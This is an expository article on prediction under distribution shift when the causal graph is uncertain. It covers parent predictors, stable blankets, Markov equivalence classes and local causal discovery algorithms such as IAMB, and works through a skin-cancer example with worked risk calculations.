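# Shift-robust prediction under uncertainty about the causal graph

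## Distribution shift, causal parents and the all-feature model

Shift-robust prediction aims to build statistical models that stay accurate when the population they are used on differs from the one that supplied their data, a difference called a distribution shift. Shifts arise when a hospital adopts a risk score from another country, when a measuring instrument ages, or when people change their behaviour because a model now scores them. Some causal methods predict an outcome only from its direct causes, because the relationship between causes and outcome often stays the same when other parts of the system change. These methods work only if the analyst knows which variables are the direct causes, and analysts seldom know that for certain. Other methods account for this uncertainty by averaging over possible causal structures, weighting or choosing among sets of variables, using a few labelled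 examples from the new population, or running experiments.

Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, retell a medical case that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Developers trained a model to predict death from pneumonia using data on patients already in hospital, but intended it to help decide whom to admit. Asthmatic patients in the hospital records died less often than others because the hospital tended to send them straight to intensive care, so the model gave them a low risk of death. This prediction is dangerously wrong at triage, when asthmatic patients have not yet received that care.

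### Predictors, domains and causal graphs

A *predictor* is a function f that takes the values of some measured variables, the features X, and returns an estimate of an outcome Y. Its *risk* is its average squared error, E[(Y − f(X))²], over one *domain*, which is a population or setting with its own joint distribution of features and outcome. People fit the model on data from training domains and use it in a new domain. Within a single domain, the conditional mean E[Y | X], the average outcome among cases with the same feature values, has the lowest possible risk. With enough data, adding a feature can only lower that minimum or leave it unchanged. This is the argument for the *all-feature predictor*, which uses every available feature whatever its causal role.

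A *causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, and no cycles. Behind it stands a set of *structural equations*, one per variable, each of which gives the variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. A small system from Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, has four features and these equations:

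- X1 = U1 + m1
- X2 = U2 + m2
- Y = X1 + X2 + U_Y
- X3 = Y + U3 + m3
- X4 = Y + U4 + m4

The U terms are independent noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The m terms are constants that can differ between domains. In Kostin and colleagues' skin cancer example, X1 and X2 are causes of the disease, X3 and X4 are symptoms, and one symptom looks different in populations with different skin tones.

The direct causes of a variable are its *parents*, and the variables it directly causes are its *children*. Here Y has parents X1 and X2 and children X3 and X4. A variable's *descendants* are its children, their children and so on. The *Markov blanket* of Y consists of its parents, its children and the children's other parents. Within a domain, no other feature improves a predictor that already uses these. In this case, the Markov blanket is all four features.

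A distribution shift, in this framework, is a change in the *mechanism* of one or more variables, meaning the function in the structural equation or the distribution of its noise. An intervention is the same kind of change, made by someone who replaces a variable's equation with another. The *shift set* contains the variables whose mechanisms differ between the training domains and the new domain. In the example, m1, m2 and m3 all rise by t in the new domain while m4 does not change, so the shift set is {X1, X2, X3}. The averages of Y and X4 also rise, by 2t, but only because X1 and X2 raise them. Their equations are unchanged, so neither belongs to the shift set.

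An *invariant set* is a set of features S for which the distribution of Y given S is the same in the domains being compared. In the example, the invariant sets are {X1, X2}, the parents, and {X1, X2, X4}, which adds the child whose mechanism stays fixed. X3 cannot join either set, since a given value of X3 goes with a lower Y after the shift than before it. When nothing is hidden, the most predictive invariant set is the *stable blanket*, which contains all features except the shifted children of Y and their descendants. *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (Pfister, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term and defines it as the smallest subset of those features that predicts equally well. In that paper, the stable blanket ranges from the Markov blanket, if no mechanism changes, to the parents, if every mechanism except that of Y may change.

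### The argument for using the parents alone

The *parent predictor* is the model that uses the parents of Y and nothing else. The argument for it has three premises:

- The data include every parent of Y, and no hidden variable affects both Y and its parents.
- The mechanism of Y is the same in the new domain as in training.
- The mechanisms of all other variables may change in any way and by any amount.

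The conclusion is that the parent predictor minimises the *worst-case risk*, the largest expected error over all the domains that the premises allow.

If Y equals some function g of its parents plus independent noise, that equation holds in every permitted domain, so the error of g is always exactly the noise. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) points out that the risk of the parent predictor is then the noise variance under every allowed intervention. If the noise is not additive, the risk can rise as the parents move into regions where Y is harder to predict, but the best function of the parents stays the same.

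Any predictor f that also uses other features has a worst case at least as bad as that of the parent predictor. To show this, we can construct a new domain from the one where the parent predictor does worst, keeping the joint distribution of Y and its parents but replacing all the other features with independent random draws. The third premise permits this domain. The other features carry no information about Y there, so f cannot do better than the conditional mean given the parents, which is the parent predictor. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues prove the result this way in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2018). *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) states the linear version, in which the coefficients that minimise the largest expected squared error across domains are the causal ones.

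Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove their theorem for any invariant set, not only for the parents, but the family of domains changes with the set. For the parents, the worst case is over every domain that preserves the distribution of Y given X1 and X2, while for {X1, X2, X4} it is over every domain that preserves the distribution of Y given those three features. Neither family contains the other. If the mechanism of X4 shifts, Y keeps its distribution given the parents but not given all three features. Conversely, a domain can keep the distribution of Y given all three and change how X4 depends on X1 and X2, which can alter the distribution of Y given the parents. "Worst-case optimal" is therefore meaningful only once the family of possible domains is specified, and most of the disagreement about causal predictors is about which family to use.

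### How far the premises hold

The fixed mechanism of Y is the best grounded of the three. In *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2011) argue that the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect generally contains no information about how the cause is distributed, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other. Their example is gene splicing, where the basic machinery may be stable across species although the genomes differ. Predicting a cause from its effect lacks this protection. Reading handwritten digits, for example, means inferring the digit the writer intended from the image, and the distribution of digit given image changes whenever writers favour different digits or form them differently.

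The premise is still an assumption about a domain not yet observed. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues acknowledge that training data cannot test it, and they doubt that any useful guarantee is possible without a similar assumption.

One reason to allow changes of any size is that people react to predictors. Kühne and colleagues describe an insurer whose model uses a car's safety features, which affect claims, and its colour, which only correlates with them. Customers who can query the model may pick another colour to get a cheaper quote without changing their chance of a claim. A parent-only model prevents this, because customers can change its prediction only by changing a real cause of claims. Still, unlimited change is an extreme assumption that most deployments are unlikely to come near.

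Hidden variables are the most serious problem for the argument. In the pneumonia case, the hidden variable was admission to intensive care. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that if the records had included it, the distribution of death given pneumonia, asthma and intensive care would have stayed the same under any admission policy.

When a hidden variable affects both Y and its observed parents, a model fitted on those parents is no longer a stable predictor. For example, let X = H + U_X and Y = X + H + U_Y, where H is hidden and H, U_X and U_Y each have variance 1. Forcing X up by one unit raises Y by one unit, so the causal function is X, and its risk is 2 in every domain where only the mean of X moves. Regressing Y on X gives 1.5X instead, because a high X also indicates a high H. The regression has risk 1.5 in training and 1.5 + t²/4 after the mean of X moves by t, so it predicts better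 than the causal function until t reaches about 1.41 and worse beyond that.

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) show in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that the causal function still minimises worst-case risk if at least one of the possible interventions breaks the dependence between the features and the hidden variable, as randomising X would. In linear models, it also does so if the interventions make the features vary without bound in every direction. When shifts are bounded, another function may have a lower worst-case risk, but its mean squared distance from the causal function is at most four times the variance of the part of Y that the causal function leaves unexplained. A function chosen for those bounds can do worse than the causal one if the new domain falls outside them.

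Even with no hidden variables, a model learns the relation between Y and its parents only over the parent values that occur in training. The relation may be the same everywhere, but the model must extrapolate beyond those values, and both Christiansen and colleagues and Kühne and colleagues treat extrapolation as requiring a separate assumption.

### What the caution costs in the running example

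The skin-cancer system has no hidden variables, the mechanism of Y is fixed, and the shifts have a definite size t, so we can calculate exactly what each feature set gains and loses. We set every m to 0 in the training domain and consider linear models with unlimited training data.

Regressing Y on its parents gives the predictor X1 + X2, with error U_Y and risk 1. In the new domain, X1 and X2 are each higher by t and Y is higher by 2t, so the error is still U_Y.

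Adding the child X4 gives a noisy measurement of U_Y, the part of Y that the parents cannot explain, because X4 − X1 − X2 = U_Y + U4. Since U_Y and U4 have equal variance, the best linear estimate of U_Y is half this sum. The predictor becomes (X1 + X2 + X4)/2. Its error is (U_Y − U4)/2, which does not depend on t, and its risk is (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2.

Adding X3 gives two readings of U_Y, and the best weight on each is 1/3. The predictor is (X1 + X2 + X3 + X4)/3 with error (U_Y − U3 − U4)/3, so the training risk is 3/9 = 1/3. In the new domain, however, X3 contains an extra t unrelated to Y. The prediction is therefore too high by t/3 on average, which adds t²/9 to the risk.

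| Features used | Fitted predictor | Risk in training domain | Risk in new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 (parents) | X1 + X2 | 1 | 1 |
| X1, X2, X4 (stable blanket) | (X1 + X2 + X4)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All four | (X1 + X2 + X3 + X4)/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 + t²/9 |

The all-feature predictor beats the stable blanket while 1/3 + t²/9 is below 1/2, that is, until t = √(3/2), about 1.22. It beats the parent predictor until t = √6, about 2.45. Since the noise in each equation has standard deviation 1, this is a shift in the mechanism of X3 of almost two and a half standard deviations of its own noise. The all-feature risk is 0.44 at t = 1, 0.78 at t = 2 and 3.11 at t = 5. The last is slightly higher than the risk of always predicting the training average in the training domain, which is 3, the variance of Y there.

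The mean of X3 rises by 3t in the new domain, but 2t of that comes through Y and does not increase the all-feature predictor's risk. The increase comes entirely from the change in the mechanism of X3 itself, a child of Y. If only X1 and X2 had shifted, the predictor's risk would have stayed at 1/3 however far they moved. Kostin and colleagues show that in linear systems with additive shifts and no hidden variables, invariant sets of features keep their training risk, while the risk of any other set grows with the square of the shift, except at coincidental values of the coefficients.

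Someone who knows that X4 is safe also has no reason to use only the parents, since the stable blanket has half their risk at every t. The parents become the right choice only if X4 may shift as well. Pfister and colleagues prove that the stable blanket has the lowest error among invariant sets. Kühne and colleagues add that, when people react to a model, the stable blanket does at least as well as the parents for two common kinds of objective those people may have, though it minimises the worst case over all predictors only under further conditions.

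If the mechanism of Y changes, the ranking of the two predictors reverses. Suppose the equation for Y gains a constant c in the new domain and no other equation changes. The parent predictor misses all of c and has risk 1 + c². The children, which a causal analyst would discard as unstable, respond to the new level of Y, so the all-feature predictor recovers two thirds of the change and has risk 1/3 + c²/9.

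Whether to use an invariant set also depends on whether worst-case risk is the right criterion. If t varies across possible new domains, the average risk of the all-feature predictor is 1/3 plus one ninth of the average of t². Someone who expects mostly small shifts will do better on average with all the features, even if they know the graph perfectly. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and average performance. But the all-feature model does not always perform better on average. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a child of Y whose dependence on Y varies randomly in strength across domains. If that strength averages zero, or varies enough between domains, the invariant predictor's average error is no higher than that of a model fitted to all features on the pooled training domains.

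The pooled model also improves if its training domains differ. Pfister and colleagues consider a system with one parent and one child of Y, in which the child's mechanism shifts between training domains with variance V. The regression gives the child a weight of 1/(2 + V), which is 1/2 when the domains are identical and 1/10 when V = 8. Strong variation in training therefore leads ordinary regression to put little weight on the unstable child, without any causal analysis. The model can still predict poorly in a new domain that shifts much further than the training domains did.

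The calculations above assumed that the causal graph was known. With a real data set, an analyst isn't told which features are the causes of Y, and correlation with Y is a poor guide. In the running example, Y has a correlation of 0.87 with each child and only 0.58 with each parent, so choosing the two most strongly correlated features would select the children, X3 and X4. The analyst therefore has to decide which features to predict with, without knowing which ones are the parents.

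## What can be unknown about a causal graph

An analyst can be unsure which features are the parents of Y because the data fit more than one graph equally well, the sample is too small, common causes are missing from the records, or experts disagree. Even an analyst who is certain of the graph may not know the shift set, which is the set of mechanisms that will change in the new domain. Collecting more of the same data helps with only some of these problems.

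### Graphs that fit the same data equally well

A new example has three variables with the graph X1 → Y → X2 and the equations X1 = U1, Y = X1 + U_Y and X2 = Y + U2, where the U terms are independent standard normal noise. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026), a review of methods that infer causal graphs from data, uses a chain like this throughout.

In the chain, X1 and X2 are correlated, but among cases with the same value of Y, X1 carries no information about X2. The graphs X1 ← Y → X2, where Y causes both features, and X1 ← Y ← X2, where the chain runs backwards, imply the same pattern. The three graphs form an *equivalence class*, a set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. With normal noise, each of them can also reproduce the joint distribution. The backward chain does so if X2 has variance 3, Y = (2/3)X2 plus noise of variance 2/3, and X1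 = Y/2 plus noise of variance 1/2. Observational data, collected without intervening, therefore cannot distinguish the three graphs, however large the sample. The data do rule out X1 → Y ← X2, because that graph makes X1 and X2 independent.

| Graph | Parents of Y | Parent predictor | Its risk in training | Risk of all-feature predictor after the mean in X2's own equation rises by t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
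| X1 → Y → X2 | X1 | X1 | 1 | 1/2 + t²/4 |
| X1 ← Y → X2 | none | 0 | 2 | 1/2 + t²/4 |
| X1 ← Y ← X2 | X2 | (2/3)X2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The all-feature predictor is (X1 + X2)/2 under all three graphs, with a training risk of 1/2, because the Markov blanket of Y is both features in each graph. Prediction within the training domain therefore doesn't require knowing which graph is right.

The graph starts to matter when the mechanism of X2 shifts. If X2 is an effect of Y, the prediction rises by t/2 but Y does not change. If X2 is a cause of Y, both Y and the prediction rise by 2t/3. Using X1 alone is safe under the first two graphs, but under the backward chain its risk grows to 1 + t²/9. None of the four feature sets (X1, X2, both or neither) is invariant under all three graphs, so each is unsafe under at least one of them.

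Further assumptions can shrink the class. Ni shows that independent non-normal noise in every equation identifies both arrows of a linear chain. Knowing that all the noise terms have equal variance also identifies both arrows. The variable with the smallest variance must then come first, and here that is X1, since X1, Y and X2 have variances 1, 2 and 3. But this argument depends on the units. Recording X1 in units a tenth as large multiplies its variance by 100 and would make it look like the last variable in the chain.

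The number of graphs in a class depends mostly on how dense they are. Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) note in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes* that the average size is below four when every graph on a small number of variables is equally likely. Most of those graphs are dense, however, and the paper proves that for sparse graphs the expected size grows roughly exponentially with the number of variables. An arrow from v to w is reversible when the two variables have the same parents, apart from v itself. In the chain, X1 → Y is reversible because X1 has no parents and Y has only X1. A sparse graph contains many reversible arrows that share no variables. If there are m of them, each can point either way independently of the others, so the class contains at least 2^m graphs.

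The graphs in a large class can still all have the same arrows into and out of Y, and some classes contain only one graph, as in the skin-cancer system. Y's two causes there are independent but become dependent among cases with the same Y, which happens only if both arrows point into Y. The arrow between Y and X3 must point to X3, because otherwise X3 would be independent of X1, and it is not. The same reasoning applies to X4, so unlimited observational data would reveal the whole graph, provided there are no hidden variables and no coincidental cancellations.

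### Errors from limited data

A method that infers a causal graph from a finite sample can make mistakes that a larger sample would correct. The PC algorithm, for example, tests pairs of variables for conditional independence, removes the link between any pair it finds to be independent, and then infers the arrow directions that the results determine. With 200 cases, an estimated partial correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, so the algorithm will usually miss a true value of 0.05 and delete a real link. That error can then change the directions it infers for other arrows.

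As Ni explains, guarantees for such methods require every relevant nonzero correlation to be bounded away from zero, and parameter values that violate this condition are not rare. The algorithm can also return a different graph if the analyst lists the variables in a different order.

*Confidence Sets for Causal Orderings* (Wang, Kolar and Drton, 2023) shows that a single estimated graph can hide a lot of uncertainty. In its example, a standard method used the daily stock returns of 12 industries to estimate one causal ordering. Manufacturing comes before Chemicals in that ordering, so Chemicals would have no effect on Manufacturing. But the data were compatible with more than 10,000 orderings, about 1 in 45,000 of those possible. Although Utilities came first in all of them, the 90% confidence set for the effect of Chemicals on Manufacturing consisted of zero, a range from 0.27 to 0.41,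 and another from 0.98 to 1.09.

### Hidden common causes

Suppose an unrecorded variable H affects both X1 and Y in the chain. Ni points out that X1 and X2 are still independent given Y, so the data have the same pattern as before. But as in the earlier hidden-variable example, the slope from regressing Y on X1 now includes a contribution from H. The slope of 1 in the chain could come from an effect of 1 with no hidden variable, or from an effect of 0.4 plus 0.6 from H. It could also come from H alone, in which case Y has no observed parents. With normal noise, these possibilities can produce identical data.

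Hidden causes also enlarge the equivalence class. Jahn and colleagues note that without hidden causes, equivalent graphs always link the same pairs of variables and differ only in the directions of their arrows. With hidden causes, equivalent graphs can also differ in which pairs they link, and the expected number of equivalent graphs grows exponentially even when all graphs are equally likely.

In some systems no useful invariant set exists. Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays and from the style of the image, such as its text and colouring. The hospital department is related to both pneumonia and image style, but nobody recorded it, and style preferences vary between departments. Conditioning on either the X-ray or the style features makes the prediction depend on the unstable association, so the only invariant set is the empty one, and its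 predictor gives every patient the overall pneumonia rate.

### Disagreement among experts

Many graphs come from people rather than algorithms. *Aggregating Causal Judgements* gives the example of an aid agency that consults experts about the risk of famine. The experts agree that the relevant variables are rainfall, crop yields and political conflict, but disagree about which affects which. One expert can also supply several graphs. In *Investigating the validity of structure learning algorithms in identifying risk factors* (2024), a diabetes study, a domain expert sorted possible causal links among 22 variables by confidence. The graph had 37 arrows with only the high-confidence links, 51 with the moderate ones added and 56 with all of them.

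Published graphs rarely record this kind of doubt. *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* reviewed 72 causal graphs and found no stated justification for the arrows in 50 of them. It found reports of expert input for only 11.

In *Building causal models in pain research*, De Paepe, Gibby and colleagues (2025) built separate graphs from the literature, from eight researchers and from seven people with chronic pain, and then reconciled them. When the researchers doubted an arrow, they kept it, because leaving it out is the stronger assumption. Their arrows only run forward in time, so they doubted whether an effect existed, not which direction it ran. For prediction, wrongly adding an earlier variable to the parents of Y usually adds little more than some estimation noise. Keeping an arrow whose direction is in doubt is riskier, because the supposed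 cause may be an effect of Y that shifts.

### Not knowing what will shift

Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, consider a model that predicts disease from a patient's age, whether a doctor ordered a laboratory test, and the result. The order predicts disease because doctors test people they suspect are ill. An analyst could know this graph perfectly and still be unable to tell from the training data whether the next hospital has a different testing policy.

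The size of the shift may be unknown too. Without a limit on the shift, the worst case for the model is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones, which is unrealistic. Thams and colleagues therefore ask the analyst to state which mechanisms may change and by how much.

### Four ways to write the uncertainty down

An equivalence class is an unweighted list of graphs. Analysts usually draw it as one diagram, with arrows where all the graphs agree on direction and undirected lines where they do not. For the chain, the diagram is X1 — Y — X2. The class describes what would remain unknown with unlimited data and leaves out sampling error.

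A *graph posterior* gives each possible graph a probability, using Bayes' rule to combine a prior belief with the fit to the data. It can express sampling error, but it cannot resolve questions the data leave open. If the three chain graphs start with equal probability and the priors on their parameters are compatible, their probabilities will stay equal however much data arrives. Ni warns that incompatible priors can make one graph look better than an equivalent one only because of how the analyst wrote the model. The prior can reflect disagreement among experts, although *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) cautions that first reducing each expert's answers to a single graph may discard information about how unsure that expert was.

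A *confidence set* contains every graph or causal ordering that a statistical test does not reject. In the procedure of Wang and colleagues, a 95% set has at least a 95% chance of containing any given correct ordering when the sample is large. The procedure does not assign probabilities to the members, and an empty set suggests that the model's assumptions are wrong. In linear systems with normal noise, the test has no real power to reject an ordering. For the chain, it would tend to keep all six orderings, including the two that put Y last, which no graph in the equivalence class allows.

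The *candidate collection* lists feature sets instead of graphs. It contains the sets that could be invariant, given what the analyst knows about the graph and the shift set.

### Building the candidate collection

Kostin and colleagues build the collection from a list of possible graphs, which can come from an equivalence class or a confidence set, and a list of possible shift sets. For each pairing of a graph with a shift set, they proceed as follows:

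1. Add a node to the graph with an arrow to every variable in the shift set.
2. Find the feature sets that block every path between this node and Y. A set blocks a path if it contains a variable on the path where two arrowheads do not meet. It also blocks the path if two arrowheads meet at some variable and the set contains neither that variable nor any of its descendants. Each set that blocks every path is invariant.
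3. Keep the maximal sets, meaning those that no larger invariant set contains.

The candidate collection consists of the maximal sets from all the pairings. Without hidden variables, each pairing contributes only one set, the stable blanket. With hidden variables, a single pairing can contribute as many as 2^(d/4) sets, where d is the number of features.

In the skin-cancer system with no hidden variables, the rule gives a larger collection when less is known about the graph. The shift set is {X1, X2, X3}.

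| Knowledge of the graph | Knowledge of the shift set | Sets in the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Complete | 1: {X1, X2, X4} |
| Complete | None | 4: both parents, with either, both or neither of the children |
| Only that X1 is a parent | Complete | 7: every set that contains X1, except {X1, X2, X3} |
| Only that X1 is a parent | None | 8: every set that contains X1 |
| None | None | 16: every set |

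Kostin and colleagues consider an analyst who knows only that X1 is a parent, because an analyst could learn this by testing which sets stay stable across two training domains that differ only in X1. If the shift set is unknown, every set in the collection contains every feature that is a parent in all possible graphs. For the three-variable chain, the collection is {X1} and {X1, X2} if the analyst knows that only X2 shifts. If the shift set is unknown, the collection is all four subsets.

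At least one member of the collection predicts as well in the new domain as any invariant set does, but the construction doesn't identify which one. The best feature set overall may not be in the collection either. Even when the skin-cancer system is fully known, the collection leaves out the set of all features, which predicts best when the shift is small. A list guaranteed to include the best set of any kind can be much longer. Kostin and colleagues construct a linear system in which such a list must contain all 2^d subsets, even though the analyst knows both the graph and the shift set.

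### Which wrong arrows matter

A mistake in the graph affects prediction only if it changes the features the analyst uses. In the skin-cancer system, suppose the analyst knows the shift set, chooses the stable blanket, and draws one arrow backwards. Unlimited data would rule out both errors below, but a small sample or a mistaken expert could produce either one.

| Error | Features chosen | Risk in training domain | Risk in new domain |
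|---|---|---|---|
| None | X1, X2, X4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X4 → Y instead of Y → X4 | X1, X2, X4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| X3 → Y instead of Y → X3 | All four | 1/3 | 1/3 + t²/9 |

Reversing the arrow at X4 is harmless because X4 does not shift, so it belongs in the set whether it is a cause or an effect. Reversing the arrow at X3 makes a shifted child look like a parent, so the analyst keeps it and ends up with the all-feature predictor. Counting wrong arrows, a common way to score graph-finding methods, gives the two mistakes the same score. The harmful mistake would look better in a check of training-domain accuracy, because the resulting predictor has lower risk there.

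The error is harmless only because X4 stays fixed. If X4 also shifted, an analyst with the correct graph would drop it, while an analyst who believed it to be a cause would keep it, and the second analyst's risk would grow with the shift. Whether the wrong arrow does harm therefore depends on what shifts in the new domain. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest checking how sensitive the chosen predictor is to the choice of graph within the equivalence class. If every graph in the class leads to the same feature set under every plausible shift set, the analyst can use those features without knowing which graph is true.

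## Finding the features next to the outcome in a graph

Choosing features for Y doesn't require the whole causal graph. All members of the Markov blanket lie within two arrows of Y, and an algorithm can look for them without working out how the remaining variables affect one another. Researchers call this local causal discovery. It usually begins by finding the blanket, then tries to work out which members are parents of Y and which are children.

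### Growing and shrinking a blanket

Many Markov blanket algorithms follow Margaritis and Thrun's grow-shrink design. Yu, Liu and Li (2018), in *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection*, attribute its best-known refinement, IAMB (incremental association Markov blanket), to Tsamardinos and Aliferis in 2003. IAMB keeps a working set S of features, which starts empty.

1. Grow: among the features outside S, find the one most strongly associated with Y given S. If a statistical test rejects independence, add it to S and repeat. Stop when no remaining feature passes the test.
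2. Shrink: test each feature in S for independence from Y given the rest of S, and drop it if the test finds independence.

In the skin-cancer system, partial correlation can measure association. It is the correlation that remains between a feature and Y after removing the part of each that S explains. With unlimited training data, the grow phase runs as follows.

| Already in S | X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | Added next |
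|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.87 | X3 (tied with X4) |
| X3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | – | 0.65 | X4 |
| X3, X4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | – | – | X1 (tied with X2) |
| X3, X4, X1 | – | 0.41 | – | – | X2 |

The shrink phase then removes nothing, because each feature remains correlated with Y given the other three. It would remove a feature if the records also held a severity score, X5 = X3 + X4 + U5, where U5 is another noise term with variance 1. X5 would enter first, because its correlation with Y is 0.89, higher than that of any other feature. But X5 adds no information about Y beyond what X3 and X4 provide, so the shrink phase would drop it once all the other features are in S.

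The number of tests grows only linearly with the number of features, but *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, warns that early errors affect later steps. A feature added by mistake becomes part of the conditioning set for later tests, and a feature rejected by mistake may never be tested again.

The tests also need more data as S grows. For discrete variables, Yu and colleagues give the usual rule of at least five cases for every combination of values. With a binary outcome and binary features, testing one feature given four others needs at least 5 × 2 × 2 × 2⁴ = 320 cases. Given ten others, it needs at least 20,480.

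Algorithms such as HITON-MB and MMMB reduce this requirement by first finding the neighbours of Y (its parents and children), then the children's other parents. *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models* (Chen and Bhatia, 2025) describes a neighbour search that removes links as the PC algorithm does, but tests only pairs that include Y. It tries the smallest conditioning sets first, so most tests condition on few features, but in the worst case the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of features.

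### Separating parents from children

If some conditioning set makes a member of Y's Markov blanket independent of Y, that member is another parent of one of Y's children, not a neighbour of Y. The algorithm has to search the whole blanket for that set. Schubert, Claassen and Magliacane (2026) show in *Local Causal Discovery for Statistically Efficient Causal Inference* that several earlier methods searched only among the neighbours and could therefore mistake a child's other parent for a neighbour of Y.

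For the neighbours that remain, the orientation works like this:

1. Look for two neighbours with no link between them that are independent given some set without Y, but dependent once Y joins the set. Both must be parents of Y.
2. If A is a parent of Y, and another neighbour C has no link to A, then C must be a child. If it were a parent, step 1 would have found the pair A and C.
3. If some links at Y still have no direction, repeat the search around the neighbours of Y, then around their neighbours, until the links at Y have directions or the variables run out.

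In the skin-cancer system, step 1 finds X1 and X2, whose partial correlation given Y is −0.5. Step 2 labels X3 and X4 as children.

The three-variable chain X1 → Y → X2 needs the third step. X1 and X2 are independent given Y, so there is no pair of parents to start from. If X1 had two unrelated causes, A and B, a search around X1 would find them. Since A has no link to Y, the arrow must then run from X1 to Y. Likewise, since X1 has no link to X2, the arrow must run from Y to X2. Without A and B, the search has no other variables to use and leaves both links undirected, unless the analyst has data from several domains and can test directly which feature sets stay stable.

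When links stay undirected, the analyst can still list the possible parent sets. Schubert and colleagues, following Maathuis and colleagues, take the parents already identified and add any group of undirected neighbours whose members are all linked to one another. If two members were not linked, the pattern in step 1 would have appeared in the data. For the chain, this method gives the parent sets of the three equivalent graphs.

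If X1 also affected X2, none of the edges in the skin-cancer system could be oriented. The two causes would be dependent given every set of other variables, so step 1 would find nothing for step 2 to start from. Even with unlimited data and normal noise, six parent sets would remain possible for the outcome: the empty set, each of the four features alone, and {X1, X2}. Causes of the same disease are often related, for example through age or income, so the clean orientation in the original system is a favourable case.

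### The blanket predicts best but the parents are safer

Yu and colleagues prove that no feature set carries more information about Y than Y's Markov blanket, which can be found without knowing any arrow directions. But the proof concerns a single distribution, and the blanket includes Y's children. In the skin-cancer system, the blanket predictor is the same as the all-feature predictor. Its risk grows as X3 shifts, while the parent predictor's risk does not.

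Some results that favour blanket predictors under shift depend on Y having no shifted children. In *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation*, Javidian (2026) compared a predictor built on the blanket with one built on all features in a simulated system. In the new domain, the relation between the causes of Y and a large group of their proxies changed sign. The blanket predictor had a root-mean-square error of 1.02, and the all-feature predictor had 10.03. But Y had no children in this system, so its blanket contained only its parents.

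The comparison also overstates the danger of using every feature. Given the causes, the proxies carry no information about Y, so an ordinary regression with enough data would give them almost no weight. Both of Javidian's predictors compress their inputs into a short summary, and Javidian attributes the all-feature predictor's failure to the proxies dominating its summary. But Javidian also proves in the same paper that the two summaries are equivalent in linear systems with normal noise and unlimited training data. So the gap must come from how the all-feature model was fitted on a finite sample.

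To find the parents of Y, an algorithm must find the Markov blanket correctly and then determine the edge directions, which may depend on variables far from Y or be impossible to identify. In many systems the parents are also harder to detect than the rest of the blanket.

### Why small samples give errors in the running example

The neighbour search drops a feature if any test finds it independent of Y, so whether it keeps a feature depends mainly on the test where dependence is hardest to detect. For X1 and X2, this is the test given both symptoms, because the symptoms already predict Y so well that a cause adds little. The table assumes tests at the 1% significance level.

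| Feature | Hardest conditioning set | Partial correlation | Chance of detection with 50 cases | Cases needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each parent | Both children | 0.26 | 21% | about 170 |
| Each child | The other three features | 0.58 | 96% | about 33 |

So with 50 cases, the search will usually keep both children and lose at least one parent. IAMB has the same difficulty because it adds both children first and then has to detect a parent conditional on both. More often than not, it will stop after adding the children and return {X3, X4}, the two features a causal analyst would least want to rely on.

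Missing the parent X2 also leaves the other links to Y undirected. The search then finds only X1, X3 and X4 as neighbours of Y, and every pair of them is independent given Y, so no pair shows the pattern of two parents. The possible parent sets are the empty set, {X1}, {X3} and {X4}, which do not include the true set, {X1, X2}.

A false positive can cause similar problems. The test of X1 against X2 wrongly finds a dependence in about 1 in 100 samples. If further tests do not correct this error, the algorithm links the two causes and can no longer identify them as parents. How much a missed or false parent increases prediction error depends on the shift and requires a separate calculation.

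### When the assumptions fail

All of these steps rely on *faithfulness*, the assumption that every conditional independence in the data follows from the graph, rather than from effects that happen to cancel. Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski (2026), in *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption*, give an example where it fails. Three fair coins are the parents of Y, which records whether the number of heads is odd, with 10% error. Y is independent of any one or two of the coins, so a grow phase that tests features one at a time adds none of them and returns an empty blanket.

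With 100 simulated cases, grow-shrink had an F1 score of 0.03 on this problem. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of reported features that are correct) with recall (the share of correct features that are reported). The researchers' own algorithm, kOMB, tests features in groups and scored 1.00 when it could consider three coins together.

Lee and colleagues also show that small samples can cause similar failures even in faithful systems. When Y indicated whether exactly one coin was heads, grow-shrink found 28% of the true blanket with 100 cases and all of it with 1,000.

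The other main assumption is that no hidden variable affects two or more of the recorded ones. Suppose an unrecorded variable H affects both Y and a feature W, but W and Y don't affect each other. W is independent of X1 but becomes dependent on it given Y. Two parents of Y would produce the same pattern, so the algorithm draws an arrow from W to Y. If the mechanism of W then shifts, the supposedly safe predictor is affected too.

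Some newer methods allow for hidden variables. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables* (2024) introduced one that finds the same direct causes and effects of a variable as a search over the whole graph, provided its statistical tests make no errors. *Local Causal Structure Learning in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends this guarantee to data that over-represent some cases. In its example, the fastest-growing cells come to dominate a cell culture, so two unrelated genes can look related if both affect growth.

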